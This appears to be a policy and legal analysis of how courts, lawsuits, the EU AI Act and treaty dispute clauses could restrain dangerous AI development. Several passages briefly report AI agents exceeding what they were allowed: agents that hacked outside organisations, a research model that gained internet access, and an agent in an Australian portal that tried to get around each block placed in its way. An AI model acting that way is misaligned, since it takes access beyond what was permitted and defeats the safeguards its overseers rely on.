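Pressure on a state to comply usually comes from someone other than the court. Western governments had already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia before the March 2022 order, so the order can't have caused them. The link is clearer in the Gaza case. In February 2024 the Japanese trading company Itochu said it would end a partnership with the Israeli arms maker Elbit, citing the ICJ's order of the previous month. An AI company depends on chipmakers, cloud providers and foreign customers, any of which might similarly cut ties if the company's government lost in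 court. Their willingness to do so would depend on how easily they could replace the business.

A ruling may also help a government that privately wants to give way. Llamzon suggests that leaders can blame a foreign court for a concession they could never have offered themselves, and Nigeria's retreat from Bakassi fits this. A president who already wanted to slow an AI race might find a judgment useful in the same way. Reagan did not want a way out of the contra war when the court ruled against the United States in 1986. Congress stopped military aid to the contras in 1988, but by then the Iran–contra scandal and a Central American peace plan had done far more than the judgment to turn it against the war.

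## What can be done when no state can be sued?

The United States and China have not agreed to be sued over a reckless AI programme, and neither is likely to. A worried government can still seek an ICJ advisory opinion, which requires no defendant, or try to use national and regional laws that bind AI companies directly.

### How to get an advisory opinion

A government that wants an opinion has to persuade a UN body to ask for one. Any permanent member could veto a request in the Security Council, so requests usually go through the General Assembly, where every country has one vote. The Assembly needs a two-thirds majority for what the UN Charter calls "important questions", but in practice a request for an opinion seems to need only a simple majority. The Assembly's December 1994 request for an opinion on nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, which was 64 per cent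 of the votes cast and so short of two-thirds.

Specialised agencies can ask the court only about their own work. The World Health Organization also asked about nuclear weapons, and in 1996 the judges refused to answer because the agency deals with the health effects of these weapons, not their legality. They would probably also refuse a question about dangerous AI in general from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's technology agency.

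An advisory opinion does not require any state's consent, so an unwilling state can only lobby against the resolution requesting it or argue that the judges should use their discretion to decline. In 1923 the ICJ's predecessor declined to answer a question about Eastern Karelia after Soviet Russia, which was outside the League of Nations, refused to take part. The ICJ has never used its discretion to decline a request.

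Britain tried to persuade the International Court of Justice not to answer the UN General Assembly's questions about the Chagos Islands, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. It argued that the Assembly was putting a dispute between two countries to the court without British consent. The judges answered anyway in 2019, advising by thirteen votes to one that Britain should end its administration of the islands. Britain replied that the opinion did not bind it, but in May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand over sovereignty to Mauritius.

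### The climate opinion, before and after

The climate opinion began with a campaign by Pacific Island students in Vanuatu in 2019. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026), Vanuatu's government took the idea to the General Assembly, which adopted the request on 29 March 2023 as resolution 77/276. The Assembly asked, without naming any country, what states must do to protect the climate and what the legal consequences are for those whose "acts and omissions" (as quoted by the International Court of Justice) have caused significant harm.

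More governments took part than in any earlier advisory case. The judges received 91 written statements and 62 comments on them, and in December 2024 they heard 96 states and 11 international organisations over two weeks. They delivered a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025, almost 28 months after the request.

In November 2024 the judges had also met privately with nine scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to Carbon Brief, a climate news site. The meeting helped them understand the science, but governments could not question what the scientists said. In an AI case the judges would have trouble choosing whom to invite, because AI researchers disagree about the dangers of AI far more than climate scientists disagree about climate change.

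Governments have so far responded to the opinion mostly with another resolution. In May 2026 the Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the opinion and call on states to comply. *One Year Later* (Guiao and Santos, 2026) reports that a group led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait proposed amendments to weaken the text. A report on improving compliance is due in September 2027. *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case* (Tabak, 2026) finds that concrete policy advances have been limited.

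National courts have made more use of it. ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law charity that brings such cases itself, says litigants and judges have taken it up "quietly and pervasively". Cornerstone Barristers describe three examples:

- In September 2025 Canada's Federal Court said the opinion could influence how judges read Canadian law. It still struck out the Indigenous claimants' pleadings as too broad, but let them try again.
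- In January 2026 a court in The Hague cited the opinion when it held that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the Caribbean island of Bonaire. It ordered stronger measures, though an appeal could overturn them.
- In June 2026 a Paris court used it against TotalEnergies. The company had argued that climate policy was a matter for states. The court ordered it to count emissions from the fuel its customers burn among the risks in its safety plan, within six months.

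The TotalEnergies case is the most useful precedent for AI, because an opinion about states' duties helped a court impose a duty on a company. But the court was interpreting a French statute on corporate diligence, and the opinion alone would have given it nothing to enforce. Such an opinion would also carry the least weight in the United States, which has most of the leading AI laboratories. In an American case about young people's health, the judge gave no weight to the climate opinions, and MIR Online's *International Climate Change Rulings Show First Signs of Success* observes that US courts often avoid citing international rulings.

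### The nuclear weapons opinion

Asking the ICJ for an opinion can also backfire. In 1994 the General Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". In July 1996 the judges found, by eleven votes to three, that no comprehensive ban existed. They said using the weapons would generally break the laws of war, but they could not decide whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this part, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven who voted against him thought the weapons were always unlawful.

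The nuclear powers kept their weapons and could now point out that the court had declined to ban them. But the judges also held unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith on disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion, which gave campaigners the duty the Marshall Islands later tried to enforce. They also confirmed that states must make sure activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. Courts have relied on that passage ever since, including in the pulp mills case, and it has probably had more influence than the answer to the Assembly's question.

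### What the Assembly could ask about AI

No government appears to have proposed a request about AI. The twenty that signed the September 2026 call wanted a new institution instead. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology executives' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, belongs to a group of experts whose statements on the law of cyber operations have each attracted more than 100 signatures. The group also plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. A statement from the group on AI would have no official force but could show which propositions most specialists accept before anyone puts them to a court.

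The Assembly might ask either of these questions:

1. What must a State do under international law to assess, prevent and give warning of significant harm to other States from the development, testing or release of advanced AI systems under its jurisdiction or control?
2. Does international law permit a State to allow the development of AI systems that their developers cannot reliably control?

The question about assessment, prevention and warning is fairly clear, because the court has already dealt with all three duties in other fields. The Assembly would need to define "advanced AI systems", perhaps by reference to the UN's scientific panel on AI. The judges would probably extend the duty to prevent harm to AI accidents that could kill people or destroy property, but perhaps not to hacking that does no physical damage. The main risk is that the judges would confine the duty to the environment,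 which would leave claimants worse off than they are now, while the point is undecided. The sponsors could reduce this risk by waiting until the panel had published an assessment for the judges to rely on.

Asking the question about permission would be a mistake. Developers would dispute what "reliably control" means, and the judges would look for a specific ban and find none, as they did in 1996. Defenders of an AI race could then cite the court in their support. They might also invoke the exception for a state's survival, arguing that falling behind a rival in AI would threaten their country's existence.

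Either question would take time to answer. The ICJ can work faster than it did on climate change. In October 2025 it answered a request about Israel's duties towards UN agencies, about ten months after receiving it. If the Assembly asked about AI early in 2027, an answer might come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Even a good answer would not be binding, so it would matter mainly to national courts and legislatures, and to states negotiating an agreement.

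### Suing the developers in California

Some campaigners have sued AI companies directly. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the 2026 break-ins, including the one in Australia. It then quotes the companies' leaders on the chance of catastrophe, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the risk that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

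The plaintiffs rely on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices they challenge, including developing superintelligence, letting AI improve itself, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. They also allege a public nuisance, meaning an interference with public health or the public's use of property.

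The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling or response from a defendant.

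The plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so they may well succeed on this point. An order freezing new models is much harder to get. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the evidence of safety failures is substantial but does not mean that a court may suspend a whole category of technology. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means when a new model is better at programming but no better at chemistry, a problem that a compute cap would avoid.

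Even a complete victory would bind only the companies named in the suit. It would not stop a Chinese laboratory, a new American company or a programme run by the US government, and Congress could override it. But unlike a case at the ICJ, the suit would let the plaintiffs demand internal documents and question employees under oath if it survived the early motions, and a judge could punish a refusal. Anything that became public could later help a government prove what American officials should have known.

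US state governments are suing too. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). That request was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models, but by its own account the pause began on 20 September because a research model had gained internet access, and it ended on 1 October.

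In another suit, by contrast, the plaintiffs allege that four AI developers broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown that may have harmed paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). If that theory succeeds, pausing together will be legally risky for American developers unless a court or a statute requires it.

### The European Commission

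The European Commission can act against AI companies without first winning a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

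The Commission's AI Office has already sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the agents that hacked outside organisations. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, as well as military and national security uses. A company could therefore train a dangerous model in Texas, use it only internally and argue that the Act does not apply. The fines are also small by the industry's standards. A company with €50 billion in yearly sales could be fined at most €1.5 billion, far less than Anthropic spends on computing in half a year. Losing access to European customers would hurt more, so the power to restrict sales is probably the Commission's best tool.

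### Borrowing from the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests that the drafters of an AI treaty should study it because such a treaty, unlike most arms control treaties, would mostly restrain private developers rather than governments. He would borrow two features. National courts would act first, and an international body would step in only if they failed. Members would also have to help one another with evidence and suspects, since a company, its staff and its data centres may be in different countries. He worries in particular that a company could do forbidden work in one country and profit from it in another.

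Pearce concedes that the ICC cannot try companies, that the crimes it tries are far graver than breaking a limit on AI, and that governments are unlikely to give an international criminal court this power. The first problem is the easiest to solve. In 2016 the UN-backed tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper company of contempt and fined it €6,000. The political problem is much worse than he suggests. Neither the United States nor China has joined the ICC, and the United States has imposed sanctions on its judges. The court also has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest the people it charges.

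The threat of prison might still deter an executive who would treat a fine as a business expense, but it might also silence the engineers whose evidence a claimant needs, unless the law protected those who came forward. Countries could get much of the benefit without a new court. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make the treaty's prohibitions a crime at home, for companies as well as individuals. If an AI treaty had the same rule, any member willing to prosecute a laboratory's managers could do so.

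## How should an AI agreement provide for disputes?

Governments negotiating an AI agreement could solve the jurisdiction problem by including a dispute clause that binds every party from the day it joins. States have accepted compulsory rulings on trade and the sea, but mostly not on weapons, the closest subject to dangerous AI.

### Five existing models

| Treaty | Operative words | What a court or tribunal can do |
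|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | None on disputes | Nothing, unless both sides have accepted its jurisdiction in some other way |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (1956) | Unsettled disputes "shall be referred to the International Court of Justice" | Rule on what the Statute means |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Referral to the ICJ "by mutual consent" | Rule if both sides agree to it at the time |
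| UNCLOS, Part XV (1982) | Disputes go to a court or tribunal "at the request of any party" | Give a binding ruling, except where a state has used a permitted opt-out |
| World Trade Organization (1994) | Members adopt a ruling unless they decide "by consensus" not to | Give a binding ruling, which can lead to authorised retaliation |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its dispute clause covers only its founding Statute, not the separate agreements with each state under which its inspectors work, so it is weaker than it looks. The standard agreement sends disputes to arbitration, with the large exception of findings by the agency's Board of Governors that inspectors cannot rule out diversion. The Board, made up of 35 governments, can call on a state to remedy a breach "forthwith" and can report the breach to the UN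 Security Council.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council may offer to mediate and may recommend a time limit for the procedure the two sides choose. The convention's governing bodies may also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it, according to the text on Lewik.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the most ambitious system for settling disputes. Before 1995, a losing government could block a ruling against itself. Now a ruling is adopted unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser still does not comply, the winner may impose trade restrictions "equivalent" to the harm it has suffered. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, which allowed the United States to disable the Appellate Body in 2019 by blocking appointments. A losing government can now prevent a ruling from being adopted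 by appealing to a body with no members. An AI agreement should copy the WTO's rule for adopting rulings and ensure that no single party can block appointments.

### Why arms control relies on inspectors

Much of the evidence in an arms-control dispute comes from satellites and spies, and governments would rather discuss it in a closed commission than in a courtroom. A political council can also accept a partial fix, while a judge has to say whether the law was broken. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The two governments argued about it for six years, partly in a commission set up for such questions. In 1989 Moscow admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar, and the treaty survived.

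Six years is far too slow for AI, though, and councils are not reliably faster than courts. Iranian exiles revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. Members also use councils to protect their allies. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation that had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack.

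The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran got round the veto by reversing the vote, much as the WTO had. If a party complained of a serious breach and talks failed, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. The procedure worked as its drafters had intended, but it could not make Russia and China apply the sanctions, which they refused to recognise.

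### What the AI texts provide

Under the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a dispute could go to court only if both sides agreed. No state had ratified the convention by August 2026, according to Magliveras (2026).

Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The 37 include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but not the United States. Magliveras describes the agreement's rules on voting, money and withdrawal but mentions no dispute clause. If it has none, a member could sue another only if both had accepted a court's jurisdiction elsewhere.

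It would have little to sue over anyway. The organisation is supposed to match suppliers of AI with customers, build skills and align technical standards, all in the civilian field, and duties of that kind would be hard to breach. Its Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of members present. Magliveras thinks the organisation could adopt binding principles without a new treaty. If it did, the members would need to decide who interprets them.

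Neither of the two published versions of MIRI's draft agreement gives courts any role. Under Article XI of both, a government that suspects a breach notifies the other side, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the Executive Council decides whether there was a violation. It can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. MIRI modelled this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, but left out its reference to the ICJ. A state could still sue at the ICJ if both states had optional clause declarations, as Australia and Japan did in the whaling case.

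The two versions differ on who can order a surprise inspection, and this matters more than anything in Article XI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets a majority of the fifteen-member council order one. Scher and colleagues start with a council of two, the United States and China, and require consensus, so either government could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by letting both countries run their own verification programmes with full access to the agreement's data, but spy satellites cannot see inside a server. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

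Article XII of both drafts permits "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a party should first try other measures, such as sanctions. A party may act on "credible evidence" that another state, including one outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence illegally. The council reviews the action afterwards. MIRI's researchers argue that governments would act anyway, and that writing the conditions down makes the threat clearer and abuse less likely.

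This article has serious legal problems. The UN Charter prevails over other treaties, so states cannot create a new right to use force by treaty, least of all against a country that never signed. A party might argue that its target consented to the strike by joining the treaty, but lawyers disagree about whether such advance consent is valid. A court with jurisdiction would probably treat a strike on a non-member as an ordinary breach of the Charter. The agreement would do better to stop at sanctions and leave the use of force to existing law.

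### Who decides what security requires?

Many treaties let a state depart from its obligations in order to protect its security. The wording of the exception determines how much a court can review. In the case Nicaragua brought against it, decided in 1986, the United States relied on a treaty exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The ICJ held that it could decide for itself whether the measures had been necessary, and found that mining harbours and attacking ports had not been.

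The WTO's exception covers any action a member "considers necessary" for its security, in circumstances that include war or another emergency in international relations. After restricting Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, Russia argued that the exception left the whole question to the government concerned. In 2019 a panel held that judges must check whether an emergency exists and that the member must act in good faith, but it ruled for Russia because the conflict with Ukraine plainly was an emergency. In 2022 other panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, which Washington had also defended as security measures. The United States said the WTO had no authority to review such decisions and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

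A court can review a state's use of even the broadest security exception. One treaty let France refuse Djibouti's request for a criminal file if France itself considered that handing it over might harm its security. In 2008 the ICJ held that France still had to act in good faith and give its reasons, and found that it had not given them.

An AI agreement with any such exception for training runs would be nearly worthless, since a government can sincerely believe that a more powerful model would make it safer. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the problem by banning chemical weapons "under any circumstances". UNCLOS has a narrower rule that would suit AI better, under which a state need not supply *information* if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. With that rule, a government could keep its secrets but could not exempt its conduct.

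### A sample clause

The clause below assumes an agreement with a compute cap, independent inspectors and many members.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors report that a run above the cap has probably happened or is under way. Within 24 hours the state suspends the run and seals every copy of the model |
| 1 | Any party may ask for an emergency panel. A registrar draws three members by lot from a standing list, leaving out nationals of both sides |
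| 5 | After a private hearing, the panel lifts the suspension or, if the evidence is credible, extends it until judgment. If nobody has asked for a panel, the suspension lapses |
| 30 and 60 | The claimant and then the defendant file written cases with a full tribunal of five |
| 90 | The tribunal hears both sides |
| 120 | The tribunal gives judgment. If it has not ruled by now, the halt ends |
| 134 | The losing state must have complied, and inspectors check on site |
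| 135 | If the inspectors have not certified compliance, other parties may stop supplying the state with AI chips, chipmaking equipment and cloud computing until they do |

Five standing terms would accompany the timetable:

1. The panel and tribunal have jurisdiction over every party, without reservations, in disputes about the cap, the register of chips and inspectors' access.
2. If a party refuses access for more than 24 hours, the panel presumes that the suspected run took place until that party shows otherwise.
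3. A party may withhold secret information, but may not exempt a training run on security grounds.
4. A party's absence does not stop the case.
5. Withdrawal takes twelve months. Afterwards the state must still answer claims about earlier conduct, keep its records and leave sealed models sealed.

The first step is the most controversial, because a state has to stop a training run before any judge has ruled. A run at the cap would take about two days on 10,000 chips, so it would usually be over before the panel reached a decision. The cost of a false alarm is limited. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for five days would cost $30 million at a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, and in practice the company could use them for other work. The agreement's budget could repay companies that the panel cleared. The more serious objection is that inspectors would gain power over a country's most valuable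 industry, and a government that distrusted them would never agree to this.

Some tribunals already work this fast because the questions they decide are narrow. Arbitrators at the Olympic Games normally rule within 24 hours, and ITLOS has about a month to decide whether a state must release a seized ship. The 120 days for a full judgment would suit a dispute about a number but not one about whether a government regulates AI adequately.

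That is also the reason for limiting the jurisdiction. Environmental treaties often make joining easier by letting each party choose whether to accept arbitration, and UNEP's *Article 22*, a Saudi proposal in an environmental negotiation, uses that approach. But under the 1992 climate convention, which has a similar clause, only a handful of nearly 200 parties have opted in. Making jurisdiction compulsory for three measurable duties seems better, though it leaves disputes over banned research to a political council. That is a real drawback, because better training methods may eventually matter more than computation.

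Drafters could instead send these disputes to the ICJ, which has far more authority. But it hears cases in public before fifteen judges, and its advantage in enforcement, an appeal to the Security Council, is useless against a permanent member.

A presumption against states that refuse inspection would fix the problem in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, where Serbia withheld files and the judges drew no stated conclusion from it. But a government could abuse the presumption by requesting an inspection of a rival's military site to make the rival choose between exposing secrets and losing a case. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may cover equipment and switch off computer screens, provided it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way. An AI agreement should allow the same, and let a state rebut the presumption with electricity readings or chip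 logs.

Some evidence would still be too sensitive for the other side to see. British and Canadian courts handle this in security cases by appointing lawyers with clearance, who challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who cannot see it. The panel could draw such lawyers from neutral countries. The lawyers could not discuss the evidence with the government they were helping, so they might miss a flaw that its engineers would have spotted.

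An AI agreement should let a case proceed even if a state refuses to take part, as UNCLOS does. When China boycotted the South China Sea case, the president of ITLOS appointed four of the five arbitrators, and the arbitrators treated a paper China had published as its objection to jurisdiction. China then criticized how they had been chosen. Choosing arbitrators by lot from a list all parties had approved in advance would weaken that complaint, but it would not make an absent state comply with the ruling.

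The WTO's rule that retaliation must be equivalent to the harm done would not work for the response on day 135. A training run may break the cap without harming anyone, and the rule would then allow no retaliation. The clause therefore has the response restrict the materials needed for further runs, and ends it when the state complies. This would hurt a country that imports its chips much more than one that designs or makes them. The tribunal should also rule within 30 days on any complaint that a response goes too far.

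The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a withdrawing state to give three months' notice and describe the events that have put its "supreme interests" at risk. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and claimed in 2003 that it had to wait only one more day. Both MIRI drafts require twelve months' notice. The *Tentative Draft* would also make a state hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. This would stop states from withdrawing to escape limits on those clusters, but few governments would join a treaty they could leave only by giving up their AI industry. It is easier for governments to accept that they will remain answerable for what they did as members, and there is a precedent. The European Court of Human Rights kept its power to rule on what Russia did up to September 2022, six months after the Council of Europe expelled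 it.

### Would the United States or China accept it?

China agrees to compulsory arbitration in trade. The dispute chapter of its agreement with Serbia, MOFCOM's *第九章 争端解决*, lets a government that gets no reply within ten days ask for an arbitral tribunal. In 2020 China also joined the European Union and others in a substitute for the WTO's appeal body. It is less accepting of arbitration on security. On 12 July 2026, ten years after the South China Sea award, CRI's *Cina* (2026), from China's state radio, still listed among its recommended articles a headline calling the award a worthless piece of paper.

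The United States accepts inspections more readily than international courts, though it limits inspections too. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a 1998 statute lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Congress would probably demand that the president have the same power to refuse inspections of AI laboratories, and under the sample clause each refusal would count against the United States.

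The best guide to what the United States and China would sign together is their trade deal of January 2020, which has no judges. Complaints go to increasingly senior officials, and if the officials fail to agree, the complaining side may take a proportionate measure in response. The other side may not retaliate against a measure taken in good faith, and if it thinks the measure was in bad faith, its remedy is to leave the agreement. China later bought far less than it had promised. A similar clause on AI would at least give both governments a procedure to follow after an incident, but each would still decide for itself whether the agreement had been broken.

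It might be more realistic to start there and add one outside element, such as neutral inspectors who report facts to both sides. Other governments could adopt the full clause among themselves. It would cover data centres on their territory and their exports of chipmaking equipment, but not the leading American and Chinese laboratories.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments commit to deploying AI agents that carry out instructions loyally unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse an official's order to launch a run above the cap, or to split one run into three to hide its size. This could prevent a breach, whereas even the five-day panel acts only after inspectors have found one. The proposal is also meant to ease a common problem in negotiations, states' dislike of the intrusive monitoring that would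 otherwise show how they use their agents.

The proposal leaves a large gap for frontier AI because it focuses on agents that states deploy and sets aside those of private companies, which do most of the training. A government could also use an ordinary agent for forbidden work, or have engineers launch the training run by hand. Checking which agent is running on a foreign military server might be as intrusive as checking the run itself. Today's agents are also not dependable enough. The one that entered the Australian portal tried to get around each block, and an agent might do the same with a treaty rule.

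Courts would still have disputes to settle even if the agents were reliable. Suppose the cap covers a "training run", and an agent has to decide whether further training of an old model counts as a new run. Agents built by rival governments might each answer in their own side's favour. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or creating special arbitral bodies to settle such questions. The emergency panel could settle them, and the agreement could require every agent to follow its rulings.

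The article also argues that states should be legally responsible for what their treaty-following agents do. A claimant would then need to show only that a state's agent had broken the treaty, not that the government had failed to regulate somebody else. Inspectors would have to determine whether the government had switched off the agent's refusal to violate the treaty before the breach.
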